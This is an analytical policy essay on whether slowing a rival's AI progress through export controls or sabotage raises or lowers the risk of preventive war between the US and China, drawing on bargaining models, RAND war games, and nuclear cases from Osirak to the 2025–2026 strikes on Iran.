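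In the last row, which is the important one for delay, the measures work for ten periods and then the old rate of decline returns. If the declining state expects this, the condition for war holds at the start, while the measures are still working, so slowing the decline neither prevents the war nor postpones it. Even if the rival handed over everything for one period and the declining state attacked in the next, the declining state would get only 0.745, because its odds would have fallen by then.

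A complete stop would at least postpone the war. Suppose the measures hold the odds at 0.8 for ten periods before they resume falling by 0.03 a period. The two states could then share the benefits of ten peaceful periods, which could make waiting worth about 0.77 to the declining state. The war would come when the decline resumed. To make waiting worthwhile in this example, the measures would have to cut the fall to about 0.005 a period or less.

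Export controls on AI chips may have this kind of time limit, since China's own chipmakers could make up for the lost imports sometime in the 2030s. A government that expects the contest to last that long could face the situation described in the last row of the table.

The historical evidence for such a strong effect is weak. Bell and Johnson (2015) found that expected shifts in power do predict conflict, but their measure explains less than 1 percent of the variation. The model also leaves out a possible alternative to war, in which the declining state offers its rival a generous settlement in return for not gaining any further. In the example, freezing the odds at 0.8 would protect the declining state's position without a war. For AI, the equivalent would be a pause that both sides could verify, on terms the rival preferred to continuing to catch up.

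### When the ability to slow a rival emboldens it

Krainin's condition takes the rival's rise as given, but in Schram's *When Deterrence Fails*, the rising state decides how much to invest in a technology, such as a nuclear program, that will make it stronger. Its opponent can accept the investment, hassle the rising state or go to war. The opponent knows how good it is at hassling, but the rising state only partly knows this, so it can't be sure how much it can invest before it provokes a response.

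One might expect that being better at hassling would always help. Schram finds two ways in which it can make the opponent worse off:

- **It can embolden the rising state.** If the opponent is poor at hassling, a 10 percent larger investment might make war 10 percent more likely, and the rising state holds back. If the opponent is good at it, a 90 percent larger investment might add only the same 10 percent, and the rising state may decide that the gamble is worth it.
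- **It can make the opponent predictable.** A state that might go to war can often bluff. Once everyone can see that it has a cheaper option, the rising state expects hassling instead of war and invests accordingly.

Schram applies the first mechanism to Saddam Hussein before 2003 and the second to the proxy wars of the Cold War. In his model, a state could rationally turn down a free improvement in its ability to hassle.

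The danger comes mainly from capabilities that the rival can see. Israel's earlier airstrikes were public knowledge when Syria began building its reactor, but Syria probably didn't know that Israel could disable its air defenses with a cyberattack. Schram counts announced weapons upgrades, military exercises and deliberate leaks as public improvements. A government that advertised its ability to ruin training runs might therefore encourage its rival to build more data centers, assuming it would lose some months at worst.

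But American skill at sabotage can't weaken the threat of war if Beijing already thinks that Washington would never attack over AI. The effect should be larger if leaders come to treat AGI as a matter of survival, because the threat would then be more credible.

### Who would attack?

In the month-24 example, the rival has until month 24 to prevent a monopoly on AGI. The leader then has 18 months, until month 42, to attack in defense of that monopoly, compared with 6 months without export controls and sabotage.

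Burdette and Demelash used a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war to analyze three scenarios. On that basis, they judged the leader's motive to be the more dangerous one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that finding.

A monopoly on AGI is the more dangerous case, although Krainin's formula at first seems to suggest the opposite. The rival faces one large drop in its prospects when the leader reaches AGI, and a large enough drop can cause war by itself. If the rival's chance of winning is about to fall from 30 to 5 percent, attacking is worth 0.25 to it, and one more period of peace is worth at most about 0.12. The monopoly may still be more dangerous partly because the rival would have to attack on the basis of a forecast, against a stronger opponent, before anyone had shown that AGI was possible.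 A leader with a monopoly would already know what AGI could do, and might believe that AGI reduced its losses from an attack and made success more likely.

If a monopoly tempts the leader to attack, a longer lead could raise the total risk of an attack. If the risk were 1 percent for each month of monopoly, it would come to about 6 percent over 6 months and about 17 percent over 18 months. But the risk may not be the same every month. A leader that expects to keep its monopoly for another year has little reason to hurry, and the temptation would probably be strongest shortly before the rival caught up. In that case, the extra months would mostly delay the risk rather than add to it.

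An attack on data centers would also be less decisive than a war in Krainin's model, which settles who gets what for good. In the compute-denial model, no strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed the victim by more than three years. Suppose the leader's odds will fall from 0.8 to 0.5 over ten periods and stay there. A decisive war is worth 0.75 to the leader and peace at most 0.632, so the leader attacks. But if an attack only holds the odds at 0.8 for 20 periods before they drop to 0.5, it is worth at most about 0.60, and the leader does better to negotiate.

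### The debate about striking data centers

People in Washington have begun to discuss such attacks openly. In an August 2026 CNAS study, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The study divides the approach of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. If a surprise breakthrough put China ahead, Stokes wrote, the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on data centers before China finished building AGI.

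In this scenario the United States is the follower and is trying to prevent a Chinese monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely reason for war. Stokes also thinks planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war. If AGI arrived without a visible event, they might not know whether they were still acting before it. He said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify an attack.

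Stokes also considers sabotage by insiders and hackers. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But Schram's work suggests that if Beijing also believes Washington would choose the milder option, it has less reason to slow down.

The proposal to strike Chinese data centers drew harsh criticism. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike them because of how someone might use them in the future. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) repeated the charge in the headline of its report, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026). According to the report, the proposal turns an imagined technology into a reason to attack civilian infrastructure and pushes technological competition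 directly toward a hot war.

The study recommends an exercise, not an attack, and also calls for talks with China that cover AGI. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Chinese readers were more likely to hear about the strikes than about the rest of the study. A public exercise could do some of the damage Mueller warns about even if no American official ever wanted to carry out the plan.

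In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is weak evidence about whether a nuclear power would start a war by attacking another nuclear power's data centers, because Iran was already fighting and Amazon's buildings were in third countries.

### What players did in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how people might respond to a shift of this kind. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and participants had to recommend a course of action to the president.

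The participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help. The participants had to judge both claims. They also debated what was holding the companies back, and often favored more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, which would speed up the American program rather than slow the Chinese one.

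Participants disagreed most over whether the first country to reach AGI would keep an advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that could help American AI but make relations between the United States and China less stable. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's danger to humanity recommended speeding up the American program or countering the Chinese one, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

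A few dozen hours of role-playing can't show what a president would do, and the published summary doesn't give the number of participants who favored force. But the exercises suggest how the argument for a lasting lead could strengthen the argument for war. A president who believed that AGI gave its owner a permanent advantage would find it much harder to let China close the gap. The same belief makes a delay of a year or two seem so valuable.

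Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a dilemma for AI policy experts, drawing on RAND's work on preventive attack. It says that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning leaders about how much AI could change might therefore increase the danger, but keeping them uninformed would leave them unprepared. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more hopeful. It argues that AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, but that political and military realities would limit the value of both advantages. If policymakers accept this, preventive conflict should be unlikely.

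### Nuclear deterrence

A war between the United States and China would be far more costly than the war in the worked example. If the leader's chance of winning keeps falling by 0.03 a period until it reaches zero, the condition for war is no longer met once war costs each side 0.25, or a quarter of what they are contesting. If the decline stops at even odds, a cost of 0.12 is enough to rule out war.

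A leader may hope that a strike on data centers would stay limited. Suppose each side loses the equivalent of 0.05 of the prize's value if the strike stays limited, and the equivalent of its full value if the strike leads to nuclear war. A 7 percent risk of nuclear war then raises the average loss to about 0.12, and a 21 percent risk raises it to 0.25. Most leaders would probably consider nuclear war much worse than this, so even smaller risks would deter them.

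Nuclear weapons also give the declining state less to fear. If Fearon's argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is right, a country that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion. IAPS likewise thinks that even superintelligence would struggle to disable an arsenal before its owner noticed and responded. If so, *p* falls less than one would expect from comparing the two countries' AI.

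This protection depends partly on leaders' confidence in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to use their nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if the fears were unfounded. A lead could therefore cause a nuclear war even if it left the rival's deterrent intact, if the rival believed it hadn't. A weaker state that was losing ground might also let AI make some nuclear decisions, as the Soviet Union partly automated its launch decisions with the "dead hand" system.

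### Uncertainty about AGI

A leader can't know how fast its advantage will shrink. Suppose the leader in the example sees a one-in-three chance that its odds will fall by 0.03 a period and a two-in-three chance that they won't fall at all. It then expects an average decline of no more than 0.01 a period, so the condition for war isn't met. Doubt lowers the expected decline here, as a successful slowdown would. The leader will also know more in a few months about which forecast was right, which is a reason to wait that the formula leaves out.

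But uncertainty can also increase the pressure to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted by an Argentine military faculty, says that leaders who can't tell how large or how close a danger is may be reluctant to take great risks, or may fear the worst and act. A leader that gave the faster decline a 50 percent chance instead of 33 percent would meet the condition for war again.

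Disagreement about the balance of power is a separate problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and both expect to win. Secret cyberattacks can add to this disagreement. A government that had corrupted its rival's military AI would expect the rival to back down, but the rival, unaware of the damage, would see no reason to.

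### What restraint could add

A state might also make its rival's rise, or its own, less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling". The two main approaches it describes are costly signals, which show what a government wants or leave it worse off if it breaks a promise, and foreclosure guarantees, which make trampling difficult or impossible.

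Public promises are the simplest costly signal, since a government that breaks one damages its reputation. The paper identifies two reasons why a decisive strategic advantage could undermine them:

- **The power shift problem:** a penalty that seems large today could be trivial later. If AI made a country vastly richer, for instance, losing a deposit of many billions of dollars might not deter it.
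- **The type shift problem:** a government's intentions can change. A new president might want something different, and the same president might become more ambitious once dominance was possible.

According to the paper, promises probably wouldn't be enough if an adversary were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. In practice, the adversary can doubt whether AI makes such an advantage possible, whether America is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to trample others. If Beijing gives each a 50 percent chance, the overall risk is 12.5 percent.

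Suppose also that China would lose 12.5 units in a preventive war and 100 if it were trampled. Attacking and waiting then look equally bad to Beijing. If American signals lower the last of the three chances from 50 to 30 percent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 7.5 units, and waiting is clearly better. American restraint can therefore help even if it doesn't fully convince Beijing.

The promise also may not have to last long, because an adversary that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. In the month-24 example, the rival would have to trust the leader for 6 months if left alone, but for 18 months if delayed by a year. Measures that lengthen the lead therefore make a promise of restraint both more necessary and harder to make credible.

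Private companies can make it harder for Washington to reassure Beijing. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power, although a company had built it. Beijing might likewise read an AI company's talk of American dominance as government policy. The paper responds to people who see reassurance as a concession by arguing that avoiding a war with a near-equal benefits the United States too, and that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

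The argument so far covers China's reasons to attack an America that leads in AI. An American government that feared losing its lead would need reassurance from China. Beijing would have an easier promise to make, because a rival that had only caught up couldn't overpower anyone, and the United States would still have its own AI and nuclear weapons. American leaders would find that promise harder to believe if they expected China to use its industrial capacity to pull ahead afterward.

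## What happened to nuclear programs that were slowed

States have tried to slow each other's nuclear programs since 1942, when Norwegian saboteurs and the Allies began attacking a plant whose heavy water Germany wanted for nuclear research. Iraq, Syria and Iran later lost time to similar efforts. Most of the attacks were air raids, which fall on the war side of Levy's line, but Iraq and Iran also faced sanctions and inspections, and a computer worm hit Iran's program.

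### Iraq, 1981 to 2003

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The conventional view is that the raid may have kept Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the raid substantially delayed Iraq's program, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

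Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* used new Iraqi sources and found that the Osirak raid prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

These two effects could cancel out. Suppose Iraq would otherwise have started a weapons program in 1985 and needed seven years to finish it. If the raid made Iraq start in 1981 but take eleven years, it would still finish in 1992. Nobody knows when Iraq would have started without the raid, or whether it would have, so it is unclear whether the raid moved the finish date later or earlier.

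The raid didn't lead to a settlement. In 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the American-led coalition that drove it out also bombed its nuclear sites. This bombing had limited success because the coalition didn't know which facilities existed or where they were (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest after the war.

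From 1991 to 2003, the United States and its allies relied on sanctions, inspections and occasional force to restrain Iraq's weapons programs. After Iraq turned away inspectors in 1998, American forces bombed its weapons facilities for four days. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Outside pressure had therefore done much more than delay the program, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

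Iraq's own behavior helps explain why. It kept inspectors out and made false statements about its weapons, which made it look like a rising power. Schram notes that it had a reason to do this, because inspectors would have recorded where its conventional arms were, and its enemies could have used that information. According to Levy, American leaders made popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability a main rationale for the wars of 1991 and especially 2003. Whether or not they shared that fear, they could hardly have used it if everyone could have seen that the program was over.

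### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that it has tried to build another in the 19 years since.

Syria was an easy target because it had concentrated its program in one place and depended on foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that a state at such an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding new suppliers. The Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, would probably have stopped the program anyway, so we can't attribute all 19 years to the strike.

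Israel and Syria did not go to war over the raid. Israel didn't officially admit to it until 2018, which may have made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate. Israel also didn't need to use the time it had gained, because Syria never resumed the project.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to the 2015 agreement

Iran was much harder to stop because it had learned to enrich uranium itself. Enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent.

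Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 and early 2010. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the Obama administration had internally estimated that the wider sabotage campaign delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years.

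Other experts thought the effect was much smaller. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, found that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and that Stuxnet might even have benefited Iran, whose enrichment capacity kept growing. Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyber weapons are so complex to build that they mainly add slightly to strong states' advantage over weaker ones. Iran's capacity might have grown faster without the worm, so its growth doesn't prove that the worm had no effect. Likewise, it is hard to tell how much chip controls have slowed China without knowing how fast it would have advanced otherwise.

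The Stuxnet worm may have been more useful for its effect on Israel than for its effect on Iran's program. Sanger reported that one American aim was to convince Israel that there was an alternative to bombing Iran. If so, even a short delay in Iran's program could have helped postpone a war.

Sanctions did more visible harm. In 2012 they cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, but Iran kept installing centrifuges and had about 19,000 by late 2013. That year, six powers, including the United States, signed an interim deal with Iran and accepted that it could keep some enrichment.

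Under the full agreement, reached in 2015, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, limited its centrifuges and admitted inspectors in return for sanctions relief. Its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon, rose from two or three months to about a year. But many of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, so the agreement was another delay.

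Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In 2021 it started enriching to 60 percent, which takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent. By 2025, American intelligence put breakout time at one to two weeks, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

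### The strikes of June 2025

American and Israeli analysts disagreed about how close Iran was to a nuclear weapon. The Americans thought Iran would need at least three months to assemble one that it could deliver. Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The estimates differed partly because they were for different kinds of weapon, but the shorter one gave Israel more reason to hurry.

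Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, which the United States joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Estimates of the delay varied widely. The table combines figures from CSIS, a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*), and Flaherty (2026), *Trump weighs strikes against Iran for nuclear program he says he 'obliterated'*.

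| Who made the estimate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked first assessment | A setback of months |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | A delay of 1 to 2 years, probably closer to 2 |
| US intelligence, after further study | Time to build a bomb rises from 3–6 months to 9–12 |
| CSIS, if Iran can still reach its uranium | Breakout time of 1 to 3 months |
| CSIS, if its more enriched uranium is buried or destroyed | Breakout time of at least 6 to 12 months |

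The later intelligence estimate implies that the strikes caused a delay of three to nine months, well short of what the Pentagon announced. That delay is in the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. American intelligence agencies assessed through 2025 that Iran's leaders had not authorized a bomb since stopping their weapons program in 2003, so Iran might not have been trying to build one when the strikes took place.

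Much depends on Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. CSIS estimates that Iran could install a small set of centrifuges in about six weeks and use them to enrich enough of this uranium for one weapon in another 5 to 10 days. Inspectors have not been able to confirm where the uranium is.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about the program.

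### Why the United States went to war in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the June strikes. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and bombed missile sites, the navy and military headquarters. Trump listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among his main objectives and said Iran had tried to rebuild its program.

The official case is weaker on how urgent the nuclear threat was. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* judged that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main nuclear sites since June. American intelligence believed Iran intended to try to recover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). But two days after the war began, the head of the IAEA said he had no evidence of a structured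 program to make weapons.

The nuclear dispute dominated the last talks before the bombing. Washington demanded that Iran stop all enrichment and offered free fuel for civilian reactors, but Iran refused. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, which he thought would have solved the problem. The bombing began on a Saturday, two days before technical teams were due to meet.

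Reporting on the decision suggests that other motives were at least as important. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues report in *How Trump decided to go to war* (2026) that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Trump in December to approve strikes on Iran's missile sites and argued that the regime was weak. The American operation that captured Venezuela's president in January also made Trump more confident. He first leaned toward a small strike, followed by a larger one if Iran kept enriching uranium. Vice President JD Vance argued that if the United States attacked, it should "go big and go fast", and more officials came to favor targeting Iran's leadership too.

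The chance to kill Khamenei then helped set the date of the attack. *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* (Banco, Slattery and Lubell) describes a phone call less than 48 hours beforehand in which Netanyahu said there might never be a better opportunity. Both accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, who may want to shift credit or blame, but they agree on the main points.

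The choice of targets fits these accounts. The 13 categories of targets that the American military listed in April did not include nuclear facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Israel hit some nuclear sites, but after two months of war, American intelligence still thought Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a bomb. The delay from June had apparently not run out when the war began, and the war had not measurably added to it.

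The nuclear program was therefore an important reason for hostility and the subject of the final ultimatum, but a sudden advance in the program doesn't explain why the war came when it did. Preventive logic fits June 2025 better, because Iran was then close to having bomb-grade uranium. In 2026, attacking was attractive partly because Iran was weak. Levy expects the motive for preventive war to be stronger when the attacker is likely to win and to lose little, and the earlier strikes had made the likely losses from a new attack look smaller.

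The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war with Iran had cost the American military $38 billion by August 1. Iran's attacks on shipping also disrupted the world's oil supply. Fighting resumed after a ceasefire in April and again after a memorandum in June. In November the American and Iranian governments were quietly negotiating again (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). Western governments were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025.

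### When slowing a program worked

| Case | Delay | What the target did next | How others used the time | Did war follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: raid on Osirak, 1981 | Disputed, possibly none | Started a secret weapons program | No settlement | In 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait |
| Iraq: sanctions, inspections and bombing, 1991–2003 | The program never resumed | Obstructed inspectors | Containment | In 2003 |
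| Syria: raid on al-Kibar, 2007 | 19 years so far | Cleared the site | Nothing further was needed | No |
| Iran: Stuxnet, about 2010 | From very little to 2 years | Replaced centrifuges and added more | Sanctions and talks | Not for 15 years |
| Iran: agreement of 2015 | Breakout time up to about a year | Complied until after the US withdrew | No lasting settlement | 7 years after the US withdrew |
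| Iran: strikes of June 2025 | From 3 months to 2 years | Barred inspectors from the bombed sites, rebuilt little | Failed talks and a military build-up | After 8 months |

The Belfer Center brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends most on how far the program has advanced. A state that has only started may give up. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have more reason to do so. Results are mixed for states in between, because rebuilding costs more but the attack gives them a motive to get a deterrent.

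Fuhrmann and Kreps, who assembled data on attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, add that some strikes deter suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq's program after the Osirak raid. In 2012 they doubted that an attack on Iran would work, because Iran had dispersed its facilities, might be hiding others and had the experts to rebuild quickly. The missing uranium and the unvisited plant at Isfahan support their concern about hidden sites. But Iran didn't rebuild its main plants in the eight months before the 2026 war, perhaps because it lacked the means or feared another attack.

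The same data offer some guidance on when states attack. The only peacetime strikes that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found by 2012 were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, countries it had already fought in several wars. They thought an attack on Iran less likely because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel's large campaign against Iran followed the next year. The risk of retaliation seems to deter states less than one might expect. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found that governments accept serious consequences when they think the other state might use a nuclear weapon or become more aggressive.

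These cases are few, and several involve the same countries. Governments also choose targets they think they can damage, so the results may overstate what an attack on a typical program would achieve.

### Two readings of Iran

The optimistic reading is that pressure on Iran made the 2015 agreement possible. Sanctions gave Washington relief to offer, and sabotage may have helped persuade Israel to wait. The agreement probably lengthened breakout time more than Stuxnet did. It failed because the United States left it, not because Iran had secretly evaded its limits, and 16 years after Stuxnet, Iran still has no bomb.

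On a pessimistic reading, the years of delay ended in war anyway. Iran responded to pressure with more centrifuges and more highly enriched uranium, so each crisis began with a more advanced program than the last. Negotiation also became harder. Israeli or US military action cut short talks in the spring of 2025 and again in February 2026, so Iran had reason to assign a very high value to *q*, the chance in the earlier bargaining formula that it would suffer harm even if it complied.

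The optimistic reading is more convincing for the years up to 2018. Delay and sanctions created an opening that negotiators used. But the opening depended on Washington accepting some enrichment and keeping its promise of sanctions relief. By 2026, Washington was again demanding no enrichment, and Iran had already seen one agreement collapse. More delay would not have solved either problem.

Delaying Iran's nuclear program may have been worth something even if war was always going to come. A war in 2012 would have killed people earlier, and a nuclear-armed Iran might have made a later war much more dangerous. But the delay was not enough to prevent war, whereas a lasting agreement would have avoided both war and a nuclear-armed Iran.

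### How much of this applies to AI

Iraq, Syria and Iran were far weaker than the states that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons. The United States could bomb Iran for weeks without risking its own cities. Neither the United States nor China could do that to the other, so how often war followed in the table is a poor guide to the risk between them. The two countries also last fought each other more than 70 years ago, in Korea, while Israel's last wars with Iraq and Syria were much more recent when it struck them.

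AI has no clear equivalent of enriched uranium. A simple bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three or more each year, and a trained model can be copied onto a portable drive. Chips are the nearest thing to a bottleneck, but AI companies in many countries use them for ordinary business, whereas there is little civilian reason to hold 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

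A finished nuclear weapon is also a clearer threshold than AGI, but Israel and the United States, which shared much of their intelligence, still disagreed about whether Iran was two weeks or three months from a bomb. Two hostile governments would have much more trouble agreeing on when a set of AI models had become AGI.

How far along a program is seems to matter for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. China already has the researchers, models and companies it needs to continue after a setback, so in most respects it resembles Iran more than Syria. But it depends on foreign memory and chipmaking equipment, and controls on those can have an effect more like France's refusal to help Iraq. This supports aiming restrictions at equipment that China can't yet make.

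Iraq and Iran also support the earlier warning about losing track of a rival's program, and that risk is a reason to value inspections. Iraq had stopped its program, but its enemies didn't know or didn't believe it. After the strikes on Iran, outsiders knew less about the uranium than before.

Years before the strike on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer asked of the time a strike would gain, "time to do what?" She saw three options after an attack, more strikes, containment or regime change, and thought Iraq's history was evidence against all of them. The 2015 agreement was a better use of time than any of these, but it required the stronger side to accept part of the program it disliked. Washington or Beijing would face the same choice in AI, since each is unlikely to agree to give up its whole industry. If the side that is ahead will accept only the AI equivalent of zero enrichment, a longer delay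 may just give it more time to prepare an attack.
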